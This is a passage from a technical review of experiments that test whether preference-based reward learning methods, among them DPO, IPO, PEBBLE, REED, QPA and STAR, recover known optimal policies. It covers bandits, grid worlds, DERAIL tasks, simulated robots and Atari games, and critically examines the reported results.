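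The compared responses must also differ in the features that determine the reward. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and length, and the two responses in every pair have the same length, the labels cannot determine the weight on length. Latham and Moharrami therefore assume that every response has a positive probability and, separately, that the differences between compared responses span all the features. They warn that coverage may still be weak in some directions. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) likewise requires sufficiently varied responses and a choice of pairs that does not neglect the informative ones.

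### When the policy cannot express the answer

Even full coverage and unlimited labels do not guarantee recovery if the learner can represent only some policies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a uniform starting policy. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes the response with reward 2 more likely and the best response less likely.

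Suppose most of the labels compare the responses worth 2 and 1. To fit them, DPO has to raise θ so that the response worth 2 becomes more likely than the response worth 1. Raising θ also makes the best response less likely, and the average reward falls below that of the starting policy. If all three pairs appear equally often, DPO lowers θ instead and the policy improves. The labels are correct in both cases and would identify the right optimum for a learner free to choose any probabilities. The result depends on how often each pair appears because no value of θ can match all three preference probabilities at once.

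Gopalan and colleagues show that training a policy directly on the reward, with a large β, does not have this defect, because it raises the average reward within the available set of policies. For a test with a restricted policy, the fair comparison is therefore with the best policy the learner can represent, which may be much worse than the unrestricted π\*.

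## Experiments in small environments where the optimal policy can be computed

Recovery is easiest to judge in small environments, where the researcher can compute the optimal policy exactly. A bandit, like the three-action example, has a single decision with no later consequences, and a formula gives its optimal policy. In a grid world, an agent moves one cell at a time on a small map, and value iteration finds the best action in every cell.

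After the learner has fitted its reward, the researcher can use value iteration to compute the optimal policy for that reward, without any reinforcement learning. If this policy does badly under the ground-truth reward, the learned reward is wrong, and the fault lies in the labels, the preference model or the fit. In a large environment, the same bad score could also come from an optimiser that failed on a good reward. Exact planning is also a stricter test of the learned reward, because it exploits overrated actions that a weak optimiser would miss.

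### The delivery grids

Knox and colleagues ran this test on 100 randomly generated grids. A delivery van moves up, down, left or right, and each step costs 1 point. Some cells carry an extra penalty, and others a bonus of 1 point, which only cancels the cost of the step, so driving in circles never pays. The episode ends when the van reaches its destination or enters a failure cell. The grids ranged from 15 to 150 cells, with up to 30% of them failure cells. Reaching the destination paid between 0 and 50 points, and failure cost between 5 and 50. (The paper's appendix attaches these two sets of values to the wrong cells, apparently by mistake.)

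To make a segment, the program picked a starting cell and three actions at random. It labelled between 3 and 3,000 pairs of segments per grid, by partial return or by regret, with either no noise or Bradley–Terry noise. Both learners saw the same pairs, but each trained on labels generated by its own preference model. The learners assumed noisy labels even when the labels had no noise, which does little harm because a learner can closely match noiseless labels by making all its rewards very large.

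The reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of cell entered, so the learner had only a few weights to find. The regret learner's calculation was harder because regret depends on the optimal values under the current reward estimate, which changes throughout training. Instead of solving the grid again at every update, Knox and colleagues prepared a library of policies, each optimal for some randomly chosen reward, and recorded how much of each feature each policy collects on average. They then estimated the optimal value for any new set of weights from the best policy in the library. To avoid giving the learner the solution, they removed every policy that was also optimal for the ground-truth reward.

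Knox and colleagues then used value iteration to compute a policy from each learned reward, with actions tied for best chosen with equal probability. They averaged the policy's ground-truth return over all starting cells and counted a normalised return above 0.9 as a success.

The normalisation formula printed in the paper contains an error. It divides V − V_random by V_best alone, but according to the text an optimal policy scores 1, which requires dividing by V_best − V_random. For example, if the optimal policy earns 40 and a random one earns −60, the printed formula gives the optimal policy a score of 2.5 instead of 1, and a poor policy that earns −24 a score of 0.9 instead of 0.36. The experiments probably used the correct formula, since a score of 0.999 is described elsewhere in the paper as close to the optimum of 1.

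The table shows how many of the 100 grids each learner succeeded on. These totals were calculated from the paper's counts of grids where both learners, only one, or neither succeeded. The paper does not specify whether those counts come from noisy or noiseless labels.

| Labels per grid | Regret learner | Partial-return learner | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 | 39 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 | 22 |
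| 30 | 83 | 73 | 10 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 2 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 | 1 |

The regret learner succeeded more often at every training set size, with and without noise in the labels. Knox and colleagues also compared the two learners' normalised returns grid by grid, using noisy and noiseless labels at each of the seven sizes. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 12 of the 14 comparisons, and the two exceptions used only three labels. Part of this advantage comes from the labels, since regret labels already contain the result of planning ahead. The experiment therefore shows which kind of label would be more useful to have, but it doesn't test which kind people give.

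The regret learner succeeded on about half the grids with just three labels. Many of the grids must be easy, so success on one or two would be weak evidence that a method is good. Telling two methods apart requires a large and varied set of grids.

The regret learner also stopped improving after 300 labels, although its preference model is identifiable. Three things might explain the last few failures. The library only approximates the optimal values. The loss tended to fall and then spike repeatedly during training, which Knox and colleagues handled by keeping the reward with the lowest loss. Random three-step segments may rarely include the choice that matters on a particular grid. On grids this small, a researcher could replace the approximate values with exact ones and see whether the remaining failures disappear.

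### Longer segments, early endings and gambles

Knox and colleagues also tested conditions under which theory predicts that partial return will do poorly, by varying segment length between 1 and 20 steps on 30 grids. With noiseless labels, the partial-return learner improved strongly as segments got longer, and at 20 steps it did about as well as the regret learner. It improved less with noisy labels. Length made little difference to the regret learner, probably because longer segments include more of an action's consequences, which regret takes into account at any length.

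In a second variation, Knox and colleagues removed segments in which the episode ends before the last step. In theory, these segments help a partial-return learner by resolving the added-constant ambiguity described earlier. Without them, the partial-return learner did worse and the regret learner was unaffected. To make the comparison fair, they used 30 grids to choose a separate learning rate for each combination of learner and dataset, then replaced those grids with new ones before the final test.

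The third variation introduced chance. On 5 × 5 grids, one safe cell paid 50 points, and every risky cell paid either a prize or a loss with equal probability. With 3,000 labelled pairs per grid and ten grids per condition, the regret learner was near optimal on every grid. The partial-return learner's results depended on the stakes:

| Prize and loss | Average value of the gamble | Better choice | Successes with noiseless labels | Successes with noisy labels |
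|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −50 | −24.5 | Safe cell | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| +1000, −50 | 475 | Gamble | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| +100, −1 | 49.5 | Almost equal | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| +100, −1000 | −450 | Safe cell | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The third row is a weak test, because either choice earns close to the optimum. The ten successes in the last row are odd, because the noisy labels contained almost no extra information about the size of the loss. Noisy labels show the size of a reward difference only if some of them are reversed, and here the outcomes differ by about 50 points or more, so the generator would almost never reverse one. The successes probably come from the rewards that the fitting procedure happened to settle on. A researcher who tested only that condition would have accepted a method that fails completely when the gamble is worth taking.

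Finally, Knox and colleagues trained each learner on the labels generated for the other. Both did worse than on their own labels. The partial-return learner did better on regret labels than the regret learner did on partial-return labels, which suggests that learning by regret may be more sensitive to a wrong assumption about the labeller.

### DERAIL's diagnostic tasks

In all these experiments the program chose the segments in advance. Many practical methods instead take them from a policy that is still training, and this can cause failures that a fixed dataset cannot reveal. Freire and colleagues included such a method in their tests of algorithms that learn from people. They compare their suite, DERAIL, to the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces of software, and they set three criteria for it:

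- Isolation: each task tests one capability or one known flaw, so that a failure points to its cause.
- Parsimony: each task is as simple as possible, so that it runs quickly, can be repeated many times and suits many algorithms.
- Coverage: the tasks together test a broad range of capabilities.

They ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps and left most settings at their defaults. The preference learner was the implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method described earlier. This learner trains its policy by reinforcement learning, so the optimiser could still be the cause of a failure. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward serves as a check, and it came close to expert performance with most seeds.

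In RiskyPath, the agent can reach a goal by a safe path or try a shortcut that leads with equal probability to the goal or to a state with a reward of −100. Freire and colleagues designed it to expose algorithms that treat a lucky outcome as something the agent can choose. One older method of learning from demonstrations failed for this reason. The preference learner avoided the mistake, but this does not show that it could handle Knox and colleagues' gambles. The best choice in RiskyPath depends only on the order of the rewards, so the safe path would still be better if the bad state had a reward of −0.1. In the gambles, the best choice depends on how large the prize and the loss are.

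In EarlyTerm, by contrast, the labels contain no information. The agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode early, and every step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so all segments of equal length tie. The learned reward therefore keeps the values it had at random initialisation, and some runs matched the expert while others did no better than chance. This is the added-constant ambiguity again, and here it makes results vary so much between seeds that a researcher who ran only one could easily have recorded a perfect score.

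NoisyObs tests whether a learner can ignore irrelevant information. The agent has to reach the centre of a small grid, and it observes its two coordinates together with random numbers, 20 by default. When Freire and colleagues varied how many random numbers it observed from 5 to 500, the preference learner's average return was higher with 50 than with either 5 or 500. More noise lowered the best results but made the results more consistent. They suggest that noise makes the policy less predictable, which gives the learner more varied segments to compare.

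In Branching, the hard exploration task, the agent makes ten choices in a row with two options each, and one wrong choice leads to a dead end with no reward. The preference learner scored lower than the algorithms that learned from an expert's demonstrations, which only had to copy the right sequence. A random policy completes the path once in 1,024 attempts on average, so only about one in 512 pairs of random runs contains a success. All other pairs are ties, and according to Freire and colleagues, the learner has to find the goal several times before its learned reward changes much.

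The labels would be sufficient if the learner were trained on the right ones. Branching has only 11 different runs, counted by the states they visit, with one for each place to go wrong and one that succeeds. These form 55 pairs, ten of which include the successful run. A researcher could label all 55, and if the learner then succeeded, that would confirm that the choice of segments had caused its failure.

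Freire and colleagues' own explanation, mentioned earlier, was that the policy avoids unfamiliar states and so deprives the learner of informative comparisons. They tried three repairs:

- Slower policy learning, which keeps the policy's behaviour varied for longer. It improved the return on Branching only modestly.
- Random actions 10% of the time while gathering segments. This raised the return on Branching and on LargestSum, a task in which the agent has to tell which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum. On every other task the results were similar or better.
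- An exploration bonus for situations that were rare in earlier comparisons. This also helped on Branching and LargestSum. It did badly on the parabola task and on a large grid with a randomly placed goal, probably because the agent explored too much.

All three repairs make the compared segments more varied, and all three helped on Branching, which supports the explanation. The third repair also shows the value of having several narrow tasks, since on one complex benchmark the gain from better exploration and the loss from too much exploration might have cancelled out.

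The weakness is specific to this way of gathering segments. In another task, InitShift, the expert and the learner start from different places, so the demonstrations never show the states the learner can reach. Only the preference learner succeeded on this task.

### Bandit tests of direct preference optimisation

DPO trains a policy on the labels without fitting a separate reward, so there is no learned reward on which to run value iteration. The researcher instead compares the trained policy directly with the closed-form optimum. This comparison can reveal serious failures even in a bandit with two or three actions.

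One failure comes from labels that always agree. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that Azar and co-authors found in a synthetic bandit experiment that DPO can overfit. It also reports that their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), can avoid the problem. The loss functions show why. Let d be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the other, compared with the starting policy. If one response wins every comparison, the two losses per label are:

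DPO loss = − log logistic(βd)

IPO loss = (βd − ½)²

With unanimous labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as d grows, whatever the value of β. β is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, but here it has no effect on where training would eventually end. In practice, the result depends on the learning rate and when training stops. The IPO loss has a minimum at d = 1/(2β), so a larger β does keep the policy closer to the start.

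In one example, two responses have ground-truth rewards that differ by 1, the starting policy picks each half the time, and β = 1. The table gives the probability that the policy picks the better response after complete training on unlimited labels.

| Generator | Known policy | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry noise | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.558 |
| Noiseless | 0.731 | Approaches 1 | 0.622 |

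With β = 10, the optimal policy picks the better response with probability 0.525. Training with DPO on noiseless labels pushes this probability toward 1, while IPO gives 0.512.

DPO exactly recovers the known policy when the labels have the noise it assumes. IPO misses it in both rows because its objective is the probability of being preferred to a comparison policy's responses, minus the KL penalty, rather than expected reward minus that penalty. A test of IPO needs the optimum of IPO's own objective as its known policy, or a correct implementation would fail.

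DPO still overfits with a noisy generator if each pair has only one label, because a single label is always unanimous. In this example, the label favours the worse response 27% of the time, and DPO then pushes the probability of the better one towards zero. IPO would stop lowering it at 0.378. To test whether DPO handles noise correctly in a bandit, the researcher therefore has to label every pair many times.

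It is also possible to start from a known policy and derive the labels from it. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, describe a case in which one policy, π⁺, supplies all the preferred responses and another, π⁻, supplies all the rejected ones. They developed the idea to analyse a method for teaching language models from written feedback, but it also suits a bandit test. Labels made this way follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with reward

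r(y) = log[ π⁺(y) / π⁻(y) ]

If training starts from π⁻ and β = 1, the optimal policy is π⁺ itself.

Suppose π⁻ picks A, B and C equally often and π⁺ picks them with probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Among pairs that contain B and C, C is preferred in 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 73.1% of cases, just as with rewards of 1 and 2. This reproduces the three-action example without specifying a reward. If β = 2, the optimum is the normalized geometric mean of the two policies, with probabilities 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506. The response from π⁺ is always preferred, but both orders of each pair occur, so DPO does not push the policy to an extreme as it does with unanimous labels.

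### Probability on actions that no label covers

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a different three-action example, in which the starting policy never picks the third action. The paper compares DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises a learned reward minus the KL penalty. PPO would end with action probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, whereas DPO can reach its minimum loss with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9.

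If the labels always favour the first action over the second, as in the earlier example of poor coverage, both policies fit them perfectly, so the loss alone would not distinguish them. For PPO, any probability on the third action would make the KL penalty infinite. If the ground-truth rewards of the first and third actions were 2 and −10, the policy that DPO allows would earn −8.8 on average, while the PPO policy would earn 2.

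The example proves that the DPO loss permits such a policy, but training may not produce it. Suppose each action has its own adjustable score, and the starting policy picks the first two equally often and the third very rarely. Training on these labels raises the first score, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged, so the probability of the third action falls. A neural network shares its parameters between responses, so raising the score of one can also raise the score of another that appears in no label. Whether DPO fails in this way therefore depends on the network, and a table of three separate scores cannot represent its shared parameters.

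In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on many versions of a grid-world task called DarkRoom. The agent has 100 steps to find a hidden goal in a dark room, with five actions to choose from at each step. The transformer then had to handle new goal locations from a few labelled examples, without any change to its parameters. A generator produced the labels by comparing two actions at a time, and it tended to favour the one with the smaller shortfall from optimal play, as in the regret model.

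Dong and colleagues adapt DPO by using a uniform starting policy and giving the rejected action a weight λ between 0 and 1. They explain that without this weight, the model could satisfy the labels by spreading its probability over many poor actions. With β = 1, the modified objective depends on p⁺/(p⁻)^λ, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected actions. Ordinary DPO treats probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 the same as 0.05 and 0.005, since the ratio is 10 in both cases. With λ = 0.5, the values are 2.24 and 0.71, so the model does better by keeping probability on the preferred action. However, the closed-form optimum no longer describes where training should end, so a researcher has to judge this version by its return.

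Dong and colleagues compared their method with a transformer trained on both rewards and optimal actions. That transformer did best on DarkRoom overall, and the preference-trained model matched it when the labelled examples were of high quality. Even this result calls for some caution, because high-quality examples come from behaviour that is already good. The labels also favoured the method, because they already reflect optimal play, as regret labels do.

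### What small environments leave out

The delivery grids remove most of the difficulty of representing a reward. The ground-truth reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already has, so the learner can represent that reward exactly, and what it learns about one kind of cell applies to every cell of that kind. A language model's reward has no such list of features. Latham and Moharrami point out that fitting a linear reward to the output of a fixed neural network does not show that the true reward is linear in that output. If it isn't, some error may remain however many labels the learner gets.

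The exact calculations do not scale to long text responses. The closed-form optimum requires a sum over all possible responses, which is easy for three actions, but there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. Latham and Moharrami call exact evaluation a substantial assumption for unrestricted text, though it can be practical for a short list of candidate responses.

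Latham and Moharrami used such a list in an experiment with a public dataset of safety and helpfulness preferences, with two candidate responses per prompt. The formula gave the policy exactly, and the average safety score on the training data rose from −1.90 to −1.60 and the helpfulness score from −0.89 to −0.65. But both scores come from rewards fitted to the labels, not from a ground-truth reward, and they say that the scores do not measure true welfare. An exactly computed policy is useful for testing recovery only if the researcher also knows the reward that produced the labels.

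Researchers can make a task harder to learn while still knowing its optimal policy. NoisyObs adds irrelevant inputs, and LargestSum requires the network to add up long lists. On LargestSum, Freire and colleagues' preference learner did poorly when its reward network received only the state as input, because the reward in that task depends on the action. These tasks reveal some failures of representation using few resources. However, the inputs added in NoisyObs are noise unrelated to the goal. In images and text, irrelevant features such as the length of a reply often correlate with quality, and a network can learn to reward those features instead.

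## Simulated robots with preferences computed from the task reward

Tests on simulated robots include much of the difficulty that grid worlds remove. A walking robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds, and its actions set the force at each joint. Both vary continuously, so value iteration cannot go through the states one by one, and the reward network has to learn which features matter. The simulator still computes the ground-truth reward at every step, so a program can label segments and score the result as before, but the best policy is unknown.

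### The true-reward policy as a comparison

The comparison here is instead a policy trained on the true reward, and its performance depends on the algorithm, settings, training time and luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that in 2018 Henderson and co-authors trained several algorithms on simulated robots, changing only the random seed, and got learning curves that did not overlap. According to the same survey, Agarwal and co-authors found in 2021 that comparing scores from five runs per task, on a set of Atari games, makes a worthless change look like an improvement more than half the time. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging.

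The random seed affects even more of the experiment in preference learning. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), it determines the starting weights of the policy and the reward network, randomness in the environment, the behaviour chosen for comparison and the labels. The main results came from three seeds. A later check added six more and averaged the middle five of the nine results. The proposed method still beat every alternative at some stage of training in three of the four environments.

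Some tasks have a maximum score that does not depend on any algorithm. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a common set of simulated robots, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and an episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, so no policy can score more than 1,000, though even the best possible policy may score less. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) avoids this problem by generating control tasks whose optimal policy is explicit. Other researchers can then check both the reported returns and the equations that an optimal policy must satisfy. This method provides an exact optimal policy only for tasks built for the purpose.

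### The training loop and its faults

Most methods for simulated robots repeat the same five steps, and a different fault can enter at each one.

1. **Collect behaviour.** The policy acts in the simulator, which may reveal the goal. Many robot tasks end the episode when the robot falls over, so the learner can discover that falling matters without any labels. Christiano and colleagues replaced these early endings with a penalty that the learner had to infer. In Atari games they covered the score with a black rectangle.
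2. **Choose pairs.** Many methods train several reward networks and pick the pairs on which their predictions disagree most. These pairs may show behaviour that the current policy never produces.
3. **Label the pairs.** If rewards are rare, many pairs tie. The program may also use information that a person could not see. Christiano and colleagues removed penalties for large joint forces from their robot tasks because those forces are invisible in a video clip.
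4. **Fit the reward.** With few labels, the network can memorise them and predict badly on new behaviour. It also learns only from sums over segments, which leaves the reward of each single step uncertain.
5. **Train the policy.** The reward keeps changing, so a policy that has stopped exploring may be stuck with behaviour that suited an earlier version. The optimiser can also overestimate the value of actions it has rarely tried.

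The loop then starts again. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons from an untrained policy, then gradually reduced the labelling rate, which reached half its initial level after two million frames. They wanted a usable reward from the start and enough labels left for the new situations that a better policy reaches.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot, called Ant, run. They trained the learner on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, or on 700 human labels, and trained a comparison policy on the true reward. Each result is an average of five runs, except the results from human labels, which come from one run per task.

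With 700 labels, the learner nearly matched the true-reward policy on every task, although its training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels it did slightly better than the true-reward policy. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Ant, however, human labels worked much better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

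The human results are rough estimates. Each comes from a single run, which cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the seed, and one of the paper's authors supplied the labels for Reacher and Cheetah. Progress on Hopper was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

Christiano and colleagues also tested seven Atari games, which were harder. They used 5,500 human labels per game, again in one run, and averaged three runs for the other conditions. On BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to training on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert the learner got near that level more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout it never did. Training on human labels usually worked as well as training on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic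 labels.

Two of the games departed from this pattern in opposite directions. On Qbert, the method worked with synthetic labels, but with human labels the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car, so the agent learned poorly from both the true reward and synthetic labels. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. A team that required success with synthetic labels before collecting human ones would have approved Qbert and rejected Enduro. However, the poor results with the true reward on Enduro would have suggested that exploration was the problem and that labels rewarding partial progress might help.

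Christiano and colleagues also used synthetic labels to test parts of the method separately:

- When all the labels came from the beginning of training, the results were poor. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.
- Choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks than choosing them at random.
- Single frames required many more comparisons than clips to reach the same result.
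- On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning to predict each segment's exact total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

Testing the five variants that used comparisons took 17,500 labels for a single robot task, with five runs per variant and 700 labels per run. At three to five seconds per label, people would have needed 15 to 24 hours to provide them. A single Atari run with about 5,000 human labels cost roughly $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing. At those prices, synthetic labels saved the most when experiments were repeated.

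### Queries about behaviour the policy has left behind

Christiano and colleagues drew their comparisons from the policy's new behaviour. Later methods often keep old behaviour in a buffer and reuse it for training. PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021, does this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns efficiently from stored experience. But the buffer also contains behaviour from much earlier policies, so pairs selected from all of it may show things the robot no longer does.

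In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) used PEBBLE to train an agent to cross a square and reach a goal. Whether they chose pairs at random from the buffer or by disagreement, the segments usually lay outside the region that the current policy visited. The labels could make the reward network more accurate across the whole square while giving the policy little help with its next move. The agent learned much faster when the program chose recent segments instead.

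Their full method, QPA, chooses pairs at random from about the ten most recent episodes and takes half of the experience for training the policy from the same episodes. It also cuts each labelled pair into shorter pairs that inherit the label. This multiplies the data, but some of the new labels may be wrong, since a segment can be better overall but worse in places. With scripted labels and five training runs per task, QPA clearly outperformed PEBBLE and its later extension, SURF, on all six locomotion tasks. When Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, performance fell.

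Freire and colleagues found that more varied behaviour helped the learner, which seems to conflict with this result, but they made the policy itself explore more. Hu and colleagues' variants searched existing behaviour, which contains good states only by chance. A learner may therefore need to explore more when it gathers behaviour but choose more narrowly when it asks for labels. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses a compromise in a method that learns from ratings such as "bad" or "good". The method keeps the 50 most recent runs, and takes some segments from those with high predicted returns and the rest from the others.

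Concentrating labels on the current policy can make the learned reward harder to reuse, because a reward network that is accurate only in the states that policy visits may fail to train a new one. McKinney and colleagues found that some learned rewards failed to train new policies.

### How a learned reward can beat the true one

Hu and colleagues treated SAC trained on the true reward as an upper bound, but QPA overtook it early in training on two four-legged robot tasks, Quadruped Walk and Quadruped Run. QPA stopped improving once the labels ran out. When Hu and colleagues supplied more labels throughout training, QPA often learned faster than SAC, and it reached a higher score on Quadruped Run.

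This is probably because a learned reward can give credit earlier. Suppose a fallen robot has to stand up before it can walk, and the true reward depends only on forward speed. The label favors a clip in which the robot stands up and takes a step over one in which it lies still. It does not indicate which moment made the difference, so the network may give some of the credit to standing up. A policy trained on this reward can then receive reward before its first step. Christiano and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result with 1,400 labels. Hu and colleagues found that the learned reward in their navigation task discouraged detours more strictly than the true one did.

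Some of the advantage may also come from the optimiser's settings, since Christiano and colleagues added a bonus for varied behaviour when the policy trained on a learned reward. A researcher could test this by giving the true-reward policy the same bonus, or by tuning both policies equally carefully.

If a preference-trained policy scores higher than the policy trained on the true reward, then the true-reward policy was not optimal or chance affected the measurement. For example, if the optimum is 1,000, the true-reward policy earns 600 and the preference-trained policy earns 660, the ratio is 1.1, but the preference-trained policy is still 34% below the optimum.

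The uncertainty about single steps can also do harm. If the network gives too much credit for standing up, the robot may earn more of the learned reward by repeatedly lying down and getting up. The network learns to rank whole segments, but the optimiser uses it to judge individual actions. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch is a central weakness of existing methods. Their method gives every action in a segment the same weight, which grows exponentially with the segment's estimated quality. It outperformed existing methods on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks.

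### How much of the true-reward performance learners recover

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) introduces REED, a method that aims to get more from each label by also training the reward network on how the environment works. Part of the network learns to predict a compact description of the next state from the current state and action. This task needs no labels, so the network can train on all the data the policy collects. A single linear layer then turns the network's internal description of each state and action into a reward.

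The experiments tested two versions of the method, distillation and contrastive, each named after its training objective. Each was run with ten seeds and noiseless labels. The setup followed B-Pref, a benchmark that also includes labellers that make mistakes. The table shows each learner's return as a share of what SAC achieved when trained on the true reward. MRN is a competing extension of PEBBLE. The last two tasks involve a robot arm.

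| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Walker Walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped Walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped Walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah Run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah Run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
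| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | Collapsed | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | Collapsed | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The gains were largest on the walking and running tasks when there were few labels. The paper's abstract says REED recovers 83% of true-reward performance on Quadruped Walk from 50 labels, but in the results table 83% is MRN's score, and REED's best is 65%. The abstract also says REED does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. In this comparison with PEBBLE, REED's better version scored higher on Quadruped Walk and lower on the other two tasks. None of the three differences is more than twice its standard error, so the results are compatible with the claim but do not establish it.

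To check what caused the improvement, Metcalf and colleagues tested the redesigned reward network without the prediction task and found no such gains. They also replaced the prediction task with another form of unlabelled training, based on altered camera images. On Walker Walk, this raised the score more than fourfold with 1,000 labels but made almost no difference with 50. Learning how actions change the environment therefore seems to be what helps when labels are scarce. However, observations in the robot-arm tasks are so similar that the distillation version of the method could make its predictions correct by representing every state the same way, which left the reward network with nothing to learn from.

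Metcalf and colleagues divide the learner's reward by the true-reward policy's reward at each stage of training, then average the ratios, so large early ratios can raise the score above 1 even when the final policy is worse. Suppose the learner earns three times as much at the first two of ten stages, when the comparison policy has barely begun to move, and 70% as much at the other eight. The average is 1.16, although the final policy is 30% worse. A random policy also need not score zero on this scale, unlike on the normalised return. On Quadruped Walk with 500 labels, both versions of REED, MRN and a fourth method called RUNE all scored 1.10. Because all four were compared with the same SAC policy, a slow start by SAC on this task would explain the result better than all four methods recovering the reward equally well. Hu and colleagues' learning curves on the same robot support this explanation.

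### More recent results

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, address overfitting and overestimated action values. Noiseless labels push the reward gap between the winning and losing segments to grow without limit, just as unanimous labels do in DPO. STAR replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε, which makes the best-fitting gap finite:

gap = log[ (1 − ε) / ε ]

With ε = 0.01, the gap is 4.6. STAR also keeps the policy close to actions that did well in stored experience. On Cheetah Run, STAR's estimated values were 7% too high on average, compared with 25% for MRN and 32% for SURF. Measuring this error requires the true reward, so a team with only human labels could not have measured it.

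Bai and colleagues tested six tasks with five runs each. They used 100 synthetic labels for Cheetah Run, Button Press and Window Open, 200 for Walker Walk, 1,000 for Quadruped Walk and 4,000 for Sweep Into. STAR's average score was 88.1% of SAC's on the three locomotion tasks and 100% on the three robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE's averages were 70.4% and 35.8%. The table shows the results on three of the tasks with parts of STAR removed.

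| Version | Cheetah Run (return) | Window Open (success) | Sweep Into (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Without softened labels | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| Without the limit on the policy | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Without either | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |

The 100% average does not mean that the robot arm always succeeded. If the full method's success rates in the table come from the same runs as the averages, SAC must also have failed sometimes, because STAR's average share could not have exceeded about 82% if SAC had succeeded on every attempt at all three tasks.

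STAR also uses a different optimiser, based on an algorithm called TD3, and its limit on the policy might also help a policy trained on the true reward. A difference in results between STAR and SAC could therefore come from the learned reward, the optimiser, or both. Running STAR's optimiser on the true reward would separate the two effects.

Label budgets still vary widely between studies. On Walker Walk, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses 500 to 5,000 comparisons from several simulated experts of differing reliability, while Bai and colleagues used 200. Scores are also hard to compare across papers, because some papers average over all of training and others report success rates.

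In some work with human labels, the learned policies still perform much worse than policies trained on the true reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) trained rewards only on human preferences, with ten seeds. On Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, the average return was −23.26 with its method and −30.58 with the standard cross-entropy loss, while policies trained on the true reward earned −3.46. The optimiser can evidently solve the task, and synthetic labels on the same segment pairs would help show whether the human answers caused the gap.

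## Language models with preferences computed from a known scoring function

A robot simulator computes a reward at every step, but text has no built-in reward. To produce synthetic labels for a language model, a researcher first needs a program that scores replies, and how much a good result can show depends on which program they choose.

### Substitutes for a ground-truth reward

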